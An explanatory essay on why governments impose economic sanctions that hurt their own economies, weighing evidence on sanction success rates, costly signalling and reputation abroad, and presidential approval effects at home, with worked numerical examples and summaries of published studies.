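# Why governments impose sanctions that hurt themselves: foreign reputation, home politics and moral expression

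## Why costly sanctions need explaining

A government imposes an economic sanction when it deliberately withdraws, or threatens to withdraw, normal trade or financial dealings with another country to pursue a foreign policy goal. This is roughly the definition in the best-known study of the subject, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). The state that imposes the sanction is the sender, and the other state is the target. Some sanctions stop all trade between the two, but most only freeze assets, block arms sales or certain exports, or suspend aid.

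Governments use sanctions more than ever. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) draws on a database of 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. About 600 sanctions programmes were in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, and sanctions of some kind now affect 27 per cent of world trade. The United States starts almost half of all cases in most years, and in 2023 it had sanctions in force against 113 countries.

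Targets often refuse to give way, though, and some sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, because its exporters lose customers and its buyers lose a cheap supplier. The total loss to the sender's economy is the sender cost. Felbermayr and colleagues report that when Western governments sanctioned Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, scholars agreed almost universally that the measures would do serious economic damage and would not get Russia out of Ukraine. Most of these scholars still wanted severe sanctions. This is odd if the only reason to impose a sanction is the instrumental motive, the wish to change what the target does or can do.

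### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, which they counted as 204 cases because some had several targets or phases. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so even a half-achieved goal with a modest contribution from the sanctions qualified. By this measure, 70 of the 204 cases (34 per cent) succeeded. Senders with modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time. Those seeking regime change succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts, and those trying to stop a minor military adventure in 21 per cent.

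The political scientist Robert Pape thought even a third was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes claimed in the study's previous edition and accepted only five, just over 4 per cent of the 115 cases it covered. In 18 of the others, Pape argues, force or the threat of it decided the outcome. For instance, India's sanctions on the princely state of Hyderabad had counted as a success, but Indian troops conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In eight more cases the target never made the concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

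Part of this gap comes from definitions. Pape counts something as an economic sanction only if the sender aims to coerce a political change through economic pain. That excludes tariff disputes and denial, which means withholding something the target needs whether or not it changes its mind. A blockade that keeps weapons from an army is denial, and it can help win a war without persuading anyone. The biggest group of rejected cases depends on a judgement about whether sanctions or military force moved the target. Pape treats military defeat as proof that the sanctions had failed, since the target had not yielded before it lost. That seems a fair test of what sanctions can do alone, but too harsh if the question is whether they helped.

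Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, responded in the journal that had published the recount, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The study's 2007 edition covered many more cases and still put the success rate at about a third, even though Hufbauer and colleagues scored Panama, Haiti and Iraq as failures because military or covert action had a much larger effect than the sanctions. The true rate probably depends on the question being asked, but on either count most sanctions do not get governments what they asked for.

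### Threats that never become sanctions

These counts may understate how often sanctions work. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) explain why in *Talking to the Hand*, using a model of bargaining. A sender normally threatens sanctions before imposing them. A target that would give in under sanctions does better to give in at the threat and avoid the damage, while a target that would never give in ignores it. Because of this selection effect, senders impose sanctions mainly on stubborn targets, and a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions misses many of the successes.

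The success rate of imposed sanctions could greatly understate the effect of the whole policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets, 40 of which would yield under sanctions. Thirty of those 40 yield to the threat alone. The government then sanctions the remaining 70, and ten of them yield. Its sanctions have a success rate of 14 per cent, but threats and sanctions together have made 40 of the 100 targets yield.

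The ten targets that held out at first were bluffing. The sender cannot tell a bluffer from a target that will stand firm, so a weak target may hold out in the hope that the sender will back down. If senders always backed down, every target would hold out. Senders therefore have to carry out some threats, even against targets that will not give in, to keep their other threats believable. Felbermayr and colleagues regard as the most important explanation for costly sanctions the idea that a sanction that fails today helps the sender win other disputes by threat alone.

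Estimates of how often sanctions threats succeed vary widely. Hufbauer and colleagues found 11 episodes that ended at the threat stage, nine of them successes, but the sample is tiny and they admit that they may have missed threats made in private. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets change their policies in over half of cases when researchers count threats as well as imposed sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi found lower success rates. Of 625 threats, 134 worked (21.4 per cent). Senders carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed, and 93 of those sanctions worked (32.6 per cent), so imposed sanctions did better than threats in this sample. Across both stages, senders succeeded in 227 of the 625 cases (36 per cent), barely above the rate for imposed sanctions alone. Some of the difference between the studies may come from what they count as success, because Morgan and Kobayashi's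 main analysis leaves out negotiated settlements.

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments behave as the bargaining model predicts, and mostly found that they do not. The model predicts that threats work better when the sender cares more about the issue, but threats over security issues, where senders presumably care most, worked less often. Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that the model leaves out companies, which find new suppliers and customers soon after a sanction begins, so that the sender's offer to lift it is then worth little to the target. The selection effect is still a good reason to distrust the raw success rate, but a weaker reason to believe that the real rate is high.

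### The logic of choice

Another reply is that sanctions are not necessarily a mistake even though they often fail. In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (winter 1999–2000), Baldwin separates the question of whether sanctions work from the question of whether a government should use them, which scholars tend to conflate. The second question depends on the alternatives. A president who faces an invasion abroad can go to war, send a protest, impose sanctions or do nothing. Even if sanctions have a poor record, they are the right choice if the other options are worse.

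A comparison of sanctions with war has to include costs as well as success rates. Baldwin cites estimates that states which start wars win between 40 and 72 per cent of them, which is better than the one-third success rate of sanctions. A government can still sensibly prefer sanctions, because wars cost so much more. In the first months after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States could have used nuclear weapons to force a withdrawal, but nobody thought the consequences acceptable, and sanctions were available on the day of the invasion.

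Inaction has drawbacks too. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States had already agreed to sell it 25 million tons of grain in 1980. President Jimmy Carter stopped part of these sales, and critics thought he should have left the grain trade alone. Baldwin points out that doing nothing would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record, weeks after the invasion.

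Baldwin's argument shows that policymakers who impose sanctions need not be fools. It doesn't explain what they hope to get from a sanction they expect to fail, or why they would choose one that hurts their own country over a protest note that costs nothing.

### What a sender might want

The political scientist James Lindsay had drawn up a list of answers in 1986, in *Trade Sanctions as Policy Instruments*. A sender may want:

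- compliance: the target changes the behaviour in dispute;
- subversion: the target's leaders or regime fall;
- deterrence: the target does not repeat the offence;
- international symbolism: other governments receive a message;
- domestic symbolism: people at home receive one.

The success rates above bear mostly on the first two. A sanction is symbolic if the sender values it mainly for either kind of message, more than for its effect on the target. Such a sanction can succeed even if the target doesn't change its behavior. Lindsay's example, which Baldwin quotes, is Britain's sanctions in the 1960s on Rhodesia, where Ian Smith led a white-minority government. Without them, most countries would have concluded that Britain approved of Smith. Baldwin thinks it is a mistake to contrast symbolic uses of sanctions with instrumental ones. He treats this case as ordinary statecraft because Britain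 was trying to influence what other governments believed.

Lindsay's list has no clear place for denial and none for retribution, which means harming a target because of a past wrong, with no aim of changing future behaviour. It also gives no way to weigh the purposes against each other or against the cost.

### Adding up the costs and benefits

For that, a formula helps. Whang, in *Playing to the Home Crowd?* (2011), writes the value of a sanction to the sender's leader as

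U = P(B) + (1 − P)(−C) + Ba − Ck

- U is the leader's total gain. Whang sets the value of doing nothing at zero, so the leader imposes the sanction if U is zero or more.
- P is the chance that the target gives in, and B is what the sender gains if it does.
- C is the cost of failure, which arises with probability 1 − P. It includes the audience cost, the political penalty a leader pays at home for making a threat and backing down, here by lifting the sanction with nothing to show for it.
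- Ba is the audience benefit: what a leader gains from being seen to impose the sanction, whether or not it works.
- Ck is the sender cost, which the sender pays whether it wins or loses.

Suppose a sanction has a one in ten chance of success, so P = 0.1. Let success be worth 50, failure be a loss of 5 and the sender cost be 10, in whatever units the leader uses to compare them. The expected gain from success is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the expected loss from failure is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The difference of 0.5 is 9.5 less than the sender cost, so the sanction is worthwhile only if Ba is at least 9.5.

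The answer is sensitive to the inputs. This table keeps B at 50 and C at 5 and varies the other two.

| Chance of success (P) | Sender cost (Ck) | Audience benefit needed (Ba) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, the rate in Hufbauer and colleagues | 10 | none |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.04, the rate in Pape's recount | 10 | 12.8 |
| 0.10 | 0 | none |

In the first row, the sanction's benefits cover its cost to the sender, so no hidden motive is needed to explain it. The dispute over success rates therefore matters here, although an average over a century of cases is a poor guide to what a leader expected in any one of them. The last row matters more, because a sanction that costs the sender nothing is worth trying even if it is unlikely to work.

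Most sanctions are close to that last row. Hufbauer and colleagues rate the damage to the sender from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss), and the average is 2, which they call trivial. Felbermayr and colleagues also find that the effects on senders are usually small and short-lived, partly because senders tend to be much larger than their targets and can design the measures to suit themselves. To test the formula against presidents' approval ratings, Whang therefore treats the sender's cost as zero and assumes that leaders hardly care about the outcome, which leaves U = Ba.

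Ignoring the sanctioning country's own costs is reasonable for a cut in aid to a small country, but when a sanction does real damage at home, those costs make the decision hard to understand. Even a sanction with a small average cost nationally can cause serious political trouble if a few industries bear most of it. The 1980 grain embargo and the later American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline fell heavily on particular farmers and manufacturers, who complained loudly. Hufbauer and colleagues compare such measures to an unfair tax on a few industries to pay for foreign policy.

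Baldwin's point about inaction also lowers the audience benefit a leader needs to prefer a sanction. If doing nothing would leave the leader 5 worse off, because the world or the voters would take it for approval, then the sanction's net value to the leader has to exceed −5 instead of zero, and an audience benefit of 4.5 is enough. But escaping blame for inaction and winning credit for action may be two descriptions of one benefit, in which case it should be counted only once.

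Either way, something has to account for the missing 9.5. Whang defines Ba as a benefit from a domestic or an international audience, which leaves its source open. It may come from foreign governments, if the sanction leads them to expect punishment for future violations, in which case the sender has a reputation motive. It may come from voters. When the League of Nations sanctioned Italy in 1935 for invading Abyssinia, the British opposition politician David Lloyd George remarked that the sanctions were too late to save Abyssinia but just in time to save the British government (quoted by Hufbauer and colleagues). Legislators and lobbies may also supply it, more by making it painful for a leader to refuse the sanction than by rewarding the leader for imposing it. The value may also not depend on an audience, and so not be an "audience benefit", if the government has an expressive motive and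 imposes the sanction to condemn a wrong, whatever the consequences.

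## Reputation: sanctions as a message to foreign governments

According to the reputation explanation, a sanction can be worthwhile for the sender even if the target never gives way, because it can deter other governments from doing the same thing later. If they see the sender punish the target at a real loss to itself, they will expect the same treatment, and some will decide that the violation isn't worth it.

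Those are hard to count, but an invented example shows how the return could be large enough. Suppose a government thinks that five countries will be tempted to invade a neighbour over the next decade, and that each invasion would harm it by 20, in the same units as before. If a reputation for punishing invaders makes each invasion 10 percentage points less likely, the reputation is worth 5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10. The leader in the earlier example needed an audience benefit of 9.5 to justify a sanction that cost 10 and would probably fail, so the effect on foreign observers alone could be enough.

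### Why the loss matters

Every government would like this reputation, including governments that would do nothing about the next invasion, so words alone prove little. Observers need a costly signal, which is an act that reveals a government's resolve, or how much it is willing to lose to get its way. The act reveals resolve because an irresolute government would not accept the losses it brings.

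Imagine two kinds of government that outsiders cannot tell apart. The resolute kind is the one in the example, which gains 10 if others think it resolute. The irresolute kind cares less about distant invasions. Each one would harm it by only 8, so a reputation for resolve is worth 5 × 0.1 × 8 = 4 to it. Leaving aside any effect on the target, a sanction separates the two kinds if

value of the reputation to an irresolute government < sender cost < its value to a resolute government

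| Sender cost | Resolute government's net gain | Irresolute government's net gain | Who would pay to be thought resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | both |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | only the resolute government |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | neither |

A sanction that costs 6 signals resolve because only the resolute government gains from imposing it. If observers also took a sanction that costs 2 as proof of resolve, the irresolute government would impose it too, so observers have no reason to take it as proof.

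This is an answer to the question that Baldwin's logic of choice left open: why a leader would choose a sanction that hurts their own country over a free protest note. Baldwin had given this answer himself in an earlier book. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) quotes the passage, in which Baldwin says that a leader who wants to show resolve may do well to avoid the cheaper ways of sending a message.

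The condition also limits what reputation can explain. A loss of 4.5 would distinguish the two governments as well as a loss of 9.5, so a sender that cared only about its reputation should accept a loss only slightly larger than an irresolute government would accept. If the sender accepts a far larger loss, it probably has another motive as well, or it believes that an irresolute government would also accept a large loss. Observers should look at the sender's net loss, since voters' approval of the sanction offsets some of the leader's loss from reduced trade.

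### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal costly. Sinking costs means taking a loss immediately, and tying hands means arranging to suffer one later if it backs down. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because the money spent can't be recovered whatever happens next. A leader who publicly vows to defend an ally ties hands. The leader loses nothing if nobody attacks the ally, but abandoning it after an attack brings audience costs, or political punishment at home.

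Fearon analysed a game for each kind of signal. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff in either game, meaning that they never send the signal and then fail to respond to a challenge. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader whose vow deters every challenger loses nothing by it, but one whose vow fails has made backing down more damaging and is more likely to fight. Fearon concedes that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in all real cases.

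Sanctions combine sunk costs with tied hands. Exports that the sender has already lost are sunk costs, and a promise to keep an embargo until the target withdraws its troops ties the leader's hands. Future losses are neither. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) calls them instalment costs, which a government will pay over time whether or not anyone challenges it. Observers may discount these costs because the government could avoid them by lifting the embargo, so an embargo is probably better evidence of resolve in its third year, when more of the losses have already occurred, than in its first week.

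Quek adds another type, reducible costs, which a government incurs in advance and recovers, at least in part, if it carries out its threat. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would have reduced American losses in a war. The equivalent for sanctions might be a country paying to arrange other gas suppliers before it threatens to stop buying from the target.

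To see which costs persuade people, Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. They learned that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 for X, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

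| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs were clearly more convincing than no cost, but low sunk costs were not (they were slightly less convincing, though the difference could be chance). The costly-signal condition predicts this pattern, which also fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Small costs persuaded people only when they were reducible.

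The participants were ordinary Americans judging unnamed countries on the brink of war, and a foreign ministry judging a trade embargo might reason differently. The result was weakest for instalment costs, the type that most resembles a continuing sanction. The difference between no cost and a high cost there was too small to rule out chance.

### Persuading partners

Sanctions send a message to potential partners as well as to would-be violators. Most sanctions have a leading sender that organises the others, who would often prefer to keep trading while the leader bears the cost. The leader can threaten them or offer them something in return for joining, but this works only if they believe it will follow through.

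Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the government leading a sanctions effort is believable because it bears losses itself. Once it has imposed an expensive sanction, it would face high audience costs if it went back on its commitments. Martin took the concept of audience costs from an early paper by Fearon. In this argument, partners believe the leading government mainly because giving up would now embarrass it (tied hands), and less because of what it has already lost (sunk costs).

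Across 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, Martin found that other countries cooperated more when the measures cost the leading sender more. The cost rating, taken from Hufbauer and colleagues, is only a proxy for audience costs, and the estimates of how many countries would join were very imprecise. More seriously, an outrageous offence might make the leader willing to bear the cost and its partners willing to join, without either influencing the other. The correlation is consistent with sender costs persuading partners, but it is weak evidence that they do.

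High costs can also make a commitment look less credible. When the United States used sanctions in 1982 to try to stop its European allies from helping to build the Soviet gas pipeline, American companies lobbied heavily to weaken them, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war with the allies. Foreigners have reason to expect a retreat when losses are concentrated on a few well-organised industries, even though the same losses might show determination if they were spread across the whole country.

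### Whether later targets take notice

The reputation explanation holds only if later targets respond to how the sender treated earlier ones. Morgan and Kobayashi's figures show that senders often back down, so later targets can learn something from a sender's record.

Peterson, in *Sending a Message* (2013), tested whether targets' responses to American sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000 depended on what the United States had recently done to other targets that resisted. Targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down, and the evidence for this was strong. They were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions, though the evidence for this was somewhat weaker.

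This is probably the best direct evidence for the reputation explanation, because it concerns sanctions and shows a pattern across different targets. It best supports the claim that a government that has already made a threat has good reason to carry it out, even at a loss, because later targets seem to notice if it doesn't. The case for punishing a violator without having made a threat depends more on the weaker finding. Peterson also compares imposing sanctions with backing down, which leaves open whether a sanction that hurts the government imposing it does more for its reputation than one that hurts it little. The pattern could also have another cause. If Washington backs down mostly when it is distracted or short of support at home, targets may resist at those times because they can see the same weakness.

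Targets have reputations to protect too, which may explain why costly sanctions so often fail. Drezner argues that governments that expect many future disputes with each other worry about how a concession now will affect their reputation in later ones. This makes a sender more willing to impose sanctions on an adversary, even at high cost to itself, and makes the adversary more reluctant to yield. Allies expect fewer disputes, so sanctions between them should be rarer, cost the sender less and win more concessions.

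Two cases from the early 1990s fit this theory. UN sanctions did damage equal to about half of Iraq's pre-war national product, but Iraq still would not leave Kuwait. Israel, an American ally, froze new settlement building in the occupied territories in 1992, after the United States had withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees and a new Israeli government had taken office. On this theory, concern for reputation produces the combination that needs explaining, a sanction that is expensive for the sender and achieves little. However, this is mostly the reputation that the two adversaries have with each other, and the theory doesn't require anyone else to be watching.

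### Too cheap to be a signal

Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, reach a much less favourable result. They model sanctions as a game in which the sender either imposes a sanction or does nothing. If sanctioned, the target gives in or resists. If the target resists, the sender either backs down or escalates with military force or covert action. The target does not know beforehand which the sender would do. If sanctions are good signals, seeing one should make the target think escalation is more likely.

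Whang and Kim fitted this game to cases collected by Hufbauer and colleagues. They included only cases in which the sender was a member of the UN Security Council or the G8, and left out the two world wars. From governments' choices, they estimated what targets believed before and after a sanction. On average, targets initially thought there was about a 42 per cent chance that the sender would escalate. Sanctions hardly changed that belief, while military challenges changed targets' beliefs much more. Whang and Kim conclude that sanctions hurt the sender too little for a target to tell a resolute sender from a bluffer.

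Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, illustrates this. In this example, the initial estimate is a 42 per cent chance that the sender is resolute, and a resolute sender always imposes the sanction.

- If an irresolute sender never does, the target becomes certain that the sender is resolute.
- If an irresolute sender does so half the time, the chance rises to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5), or about 59 per cent.
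- If an irresolute sender always does so too, the chance stays at 42 per cent.

Whang and Kim's estimates are close to the last case. Targets' belief that the sender is resolute starts at 42 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise. Whang and Kim considered the possibility that it would have little room, because strong countries impose most sanctions and targets already think them resolute.

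The result damages the idea that sanctions in general are costly signals more than the idea that expensive ones are. Most sanctions cost the sender little, so a sample of ordinary ones mostly tests what happens at a cost of 2, where the costly-signal condition also implies that observers learn nothing. The data include few sanctions with a cost nearer 6, which are the ones that need explaining.

Whang and Kim also tested for more than the reputation motive requires. They asked whether the current target came to expect force, but a sender that wants to deter later violators only needs other governments to expect another sanction. A government that has just imposed a sanction has shown that it is willing to impose one.

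None of this is evidence that expensive sanctions build a reputation. Whang and Kim found that beliefs barely changed in nearly every case, so their data contain no obvious group of sanctions that worked as signals.

### Whether observers look at the past at all

Some scholars think that imposing sanctions to build a reputation is a waste, because governments do not judge each other by past behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany. Press (2004) found in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders did not judge British and French threats in those crises by the record of broken commitments. They believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. More generally, Press argues that leaders in a crisis look at what is at stake and who is stronger now.

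If that is right, a government thinking of invading a neighbour will consider how much that neighbour matters to the sender and how much trade the sender would lose this time. It won't care much that the sender once accepted heavy losses to punish another country.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that governments learn about each other's present interests partly from past behaviour, so the two are not competing explanations. A leader who concludes that a rival doesn't care about distant colonies may have inferred this from the rival's earlier retreats without mentioning them. They also think that critics such as Press look at the wrong moment, after a crisis has begun, when leaders have fresh information from troop movements and negotiations. Reputation should matter most before that, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

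Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred negotiating to fighting since the Suez crisis of 1956, and saw its handling of Rhodesia as the latest proof. Britain's sanctions on Rhodesia may have shown disapproval, as Lindsay thought, but they evidently did not convince Argentina's government that Britain would fight for the Falklands. A government that imposes sanctions instead of using force may generally lead observers to expect nothing stronger from it.

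Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tested the point on military disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Even countries that had no part in the earlier dispute were about 60 per cent more likely to challenge a country that had yielded. The effect did not disappear when the country changed leaders.

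These results concern threats of war, so they can't show that accepting the economic cost of a sanction builds a reputation. But they are evidence against the claim that observers ignore the past, and they agree with Peterson's finding that backing down does later harm. The effect is mostly limited to the same issue, though. A country that had recently backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while backing down over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges that could have been due to chance. If sanctions work the same way, a costly sanction on an invader will mainly deter other would-be invaders and may not discourage other kinds of violations.

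## Home voters: sanctions as a show of leadership

The audience for a sanction includes the leader's own voters as well as foreign governments. When a country invades its neighbour or takes hostages, many voters elsewhere want their government to act. War is too dangerous and a diplomatic protest looks feeble, but a sanction is visible action that puts few lives at risk in the sending country. According to the voter explanation, leaders impose sanctions because voters approve of the decision, whether or not the target gives way.

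Voters can seldom judge whether a sanction is working, but they see immediately whether their leader has acted, and they may reasonably take action as a sign of competence. Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, points out that citizens find a failed sanction harder to recognise than a failed war, and that a failed war is more likely to cost the leader office. One of Liou's examples is the Canadian prime minister Joe Clark, who sanctioned the Soviet Union while opposition parties were accusing the government of neglecting its duty. Two scholars quoted by Whang say many people thought President Carter's ban on Iranian oil imports during the hostage crisis helped Carter more than it helped the hostages.

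A survey experiment, *Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs*, shows the appeal of sanctions as a middle option. In December 2011, 657 American adults read that Kazakhstan had invaded Uzbekistan and that the US president had threatened either to impose sanctions or to send troops. When the invasion posed no threat to American security, a president who then imposed sanctions got an average approval rating of 7.1 out of 10, and one who sent troops got 5.0. When it did pose a threat, the ratings were almost equal, at 7.3 and 7.1. Every participant read that the invasion was continuing, so presidents who imposed sanctions got these ratings even though the sanctions had not yet worked.

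Real leaders do not always get this credit. In 2011 President Obama froze the Syrian government's assets and banned imports of Syrian oil, but critics still accused him of doing nothing. According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, this suggests that sanctions have become too routine for much of the educated public to notice. The analysis still attributes their popularity with politicians to the same wish to be seen acting without using force.

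### Three ways voters could matter

Voters could give a leader a reason to impose a sanction in three ways:

- Reward for acting: voters think better of a leader who responds to a foreign offence. This is an audience benefit in the strict sense.
- Audience costs: the leader has already threatened a sanction in public, and voters would punish a retreat.
- Diversion: the leader is in trouble at home and wants a foreign dispute to distract people or unite them.

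These explanations predict different behaviour. A leader seeking a reward from voters needs an offence that they care about, and audience costs arise only after the leader has made a threat. Diversion depends mainly on conditions at home, so a leader might impose sanctions over a minor foreign offence that they would otherwise have ignored.

### Whether sanctions raise approval

Whang's study, the source of the formula used earlier, tests whether imposing sanctions raises a president's approval. It compares 168 American sanctions with Gallup's monthly presidential approval ratings from January 1948 to December 1999. At least one sanction began in 130 of those 624 months.

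Comparing presidents' approval before and after sanctions could mislead, because approval may also affect when presidents impose them. If presidents tend to impose sanctions after a slump in their ratings, approval would rise after many sanctions even if voters had not noticed them, because slumps often end on their own. Presidents might instead wait until they expect their popularity to rise, which would also make sanctions look better at raising approval than they were.

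Whang therefore estimated two models. In the first, presidents react to past approval, so approval in January affects whether the president imposes a sanction in February, which then affects the change in approval between February and March. In the second, the decision depends partly on how presidents expect approval to change. Because sanctions and approval then affect each other at the same time, Whang first predicted both from other information and used the predictions in place of the actual figures. This works only if some factor affects sanctions and has no effect on approval except through them. For this, Whang relies partly on the time since the last sanction, which is debatable.

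Both models allow for inflation, unemployment, previous approval, the timing of elections and the stage of the president's term. They give these average changes in approval, in percentage points:

| Event | Presidents look back | Presidents look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A sanction | +1.2 | +3.3 |
| An international crisis involving stronger measures than sanctions | +4.0 | +3.2 |
| A new president takes office | +6.3 | +5.6 |

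The smaller estimate for sanctions is more believable. It is more precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.9 points, while the larger estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5. The model behind the larger estimate also implies that voters reward a sanction as much as a military confrontation, which is hard to accept because the typical sanction is a cut in aid that few people hear about.

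A gain of 1.2 points is small. The first model implies that approval moves about 8 per cent of the way back towards its usual level each month, so half the gain would be gone after roughly eight months. The gain would help a president in a close election only if the sanction came shortly before the vote.

Webb (2018), in *Power Politics or Public Pandering*, found the opposite. Webb considered whether sanctions are unpopular because they damage the economy, popular because they project strength, or neither because the public knows little about foreign affairs. On average, presidential sanctions from 1978 to 2005 moderately reduced approval. Webb told the University of Kansas news service that some sanctions are popular (Diepenbrock 2017, *Using economic sanctions does not boost a president's approval rating, study finds*). But the effect did not depend on the reason for the sanction or on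 the target, so a president would have trouble knowing in advance which ones voters would like.

The different years covered by the two studies probably explain little of their disagreement. Of Whang's 168 sanctions, 118 date from the presidencies of Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton, and Webb's data cover nearly all of those years. Webb's six extra years could matter more than their number suggests, because George W. Bush's approval soared after the attacks of September 2001 and then fell for years. The choice of sanctions seems unlikely to explain the disagreement either. Webb studied only sanctions imposed by presidents, but Whang's results hardly changed when those imposed by Congress were excluded.

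The models differ more. Whang measured the change in approval over a single month. Webb used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the past values of all the others. It can follow a sanction's effects over many months but requires assumptions about which variables can immediately influence which others. Webb's three possibilities each imply different assumptions, so Webb estimated competing versions and compared them.

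The studies may also treat economic damage differently. Whang's models hold inflation and unemployment constant, so if a sanction raises prices and the higher prices make the president less popular, the lost approval is attributed to inflation and not to the sanction. A vector autoregression can include that loss in the sanction's estimated effect. Whang may therefore have measured how voters react to the decision itself, and Webb how they react to the decision and its consequences together. If both are right, Webb's result would be the better guide for a president considering a sanction that would hurt the economy.

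Economic damage probably doesn't explain the negative average, though. Most American sanctions have done too little harm for the average voter to feel. Farmer (1999), in *The Domestic Costs of Sanctions on Foreign Commerce*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, cites an estimate that all American sanctions then in force cost the country about $1 billion a year. National income was more than $6.6 trillion, so the loss was about 0.015 per cent, or roughly $4 a person. Voters might have heard about the losses of particular businesses through local news, but a nationwide fall in approval seems a large response to so little damage.

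The preprint *Coercion and Democracy* found that American presidents gained no popularity by imposing sanctions, though they were more likely to carry out a threatened sanction after a period of falling approval. It concluded that presidents play to the home crowd but "the crowd is indifferent". The estimates therefore include a small gain, a moderate loss and no change, so they do not establish that voters usually reward sanctions.

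Presidents may still believe that sanctions raise their approval. A later version of the preprint, *Experience Open to Interpretation* (2024), suggests that leaders see what they expect to see in ambiguous polls. A leader who thinks sanctions are popular will credit them with a later recovery in the ratings that would have happened anyway. The voter explanation is about what leaders hope to gain, so it could be true even if they gain nothing. But it is then much harder to test, because approval ratings no longer show whether leaders have this motive.

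### After a public threat

Audience costs make threats believable abroad, and they also give a leader whose threat has failed a reason to carry it out. They make doing nothing worse for the leader, who then needs less credit from voters to prefer the sanction.

The Kazakhstan experiment found large differences between presidents who kept their word and presidents who did not. These are the average approval ratings out of 10, combining both levels of threat to American security:

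| Threat | Carried out | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 7.20 | 3.80 | 3.40 |
| Military intervention | 6.04 | 4.82 | 1.22 |

This suggests that a leader who threatens sanctions may be under more pressure to follow through than one who threatens war. However, the difference of 3.40 does not measure audience costs alone. The usual experiment compares a leader who backs down with one who stayed out of the crisis from the start (Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, 2019), but this one had no president who stayed out. Participants who wanted Kazakhstan punished would have given a low rating to any president who did not punish it, even one who had broken no promise, so part of the difference is probably approval for acting.

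*Public Support for Economic and Military Coercion and Audience Costs* supports this reading. It argues that voters punish a leader for not following through on a threat only if they wanted it carried out. When the invasion posed no danger to the United States, participants did not punish a president for dropping a plan to send troops, apparently because many had never liked the plan.

Another experiment, *Trade Rage*, did include a president who left things as they were. Other participants read about a president who threatened tariffs on a country with which the United States had a trade deficit, then either imposed them or backed down. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it. Unlike sanctions imposed in response to an invasion, a tariff over a trade deficit may look to voters like the start of a quarrel. Still, the result suggests that publicly threatening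 economic measures does not force a leader to impose them if voters dislike them.

Evidence from actual threats is harder to interpret. *Coercion and Democracy* found no drop in presidents' approval after empty threats. Audience costs may be small, or presidents may avoid empty threats when they expect voters to punish them, leaving only the harmless ones in the data. Fear of voters clearly does not always keep senders from backing down, since they often do.

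Even large audience costs would explain only part of the decision. They give a leader a reason to carry out a threat that hurts the leader's own country, but they don't explain why the leader didn't choose a less harmful threat. A leader who expected the target to give in might not have worried about the harm, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. In that case, the leader made the threat to change the target's behaviour, and voters matter only because it failed.

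### Trouble at home

The idea of diversion comes from research on war, where scholars have long suspected that unpopular leaders start conflicts abroad to distract the public. Liou argues that sanctions can serve the same purpose at less risk by giving people a foreign opponent to unite against, drawing attention away from domestic problems and making the government look competent. People notice sanctions less readily than wars, so a government may have to publicize them. Chinese state media, for instance, reported heavily on China's sanctions against the United States and the European Union in 2021.

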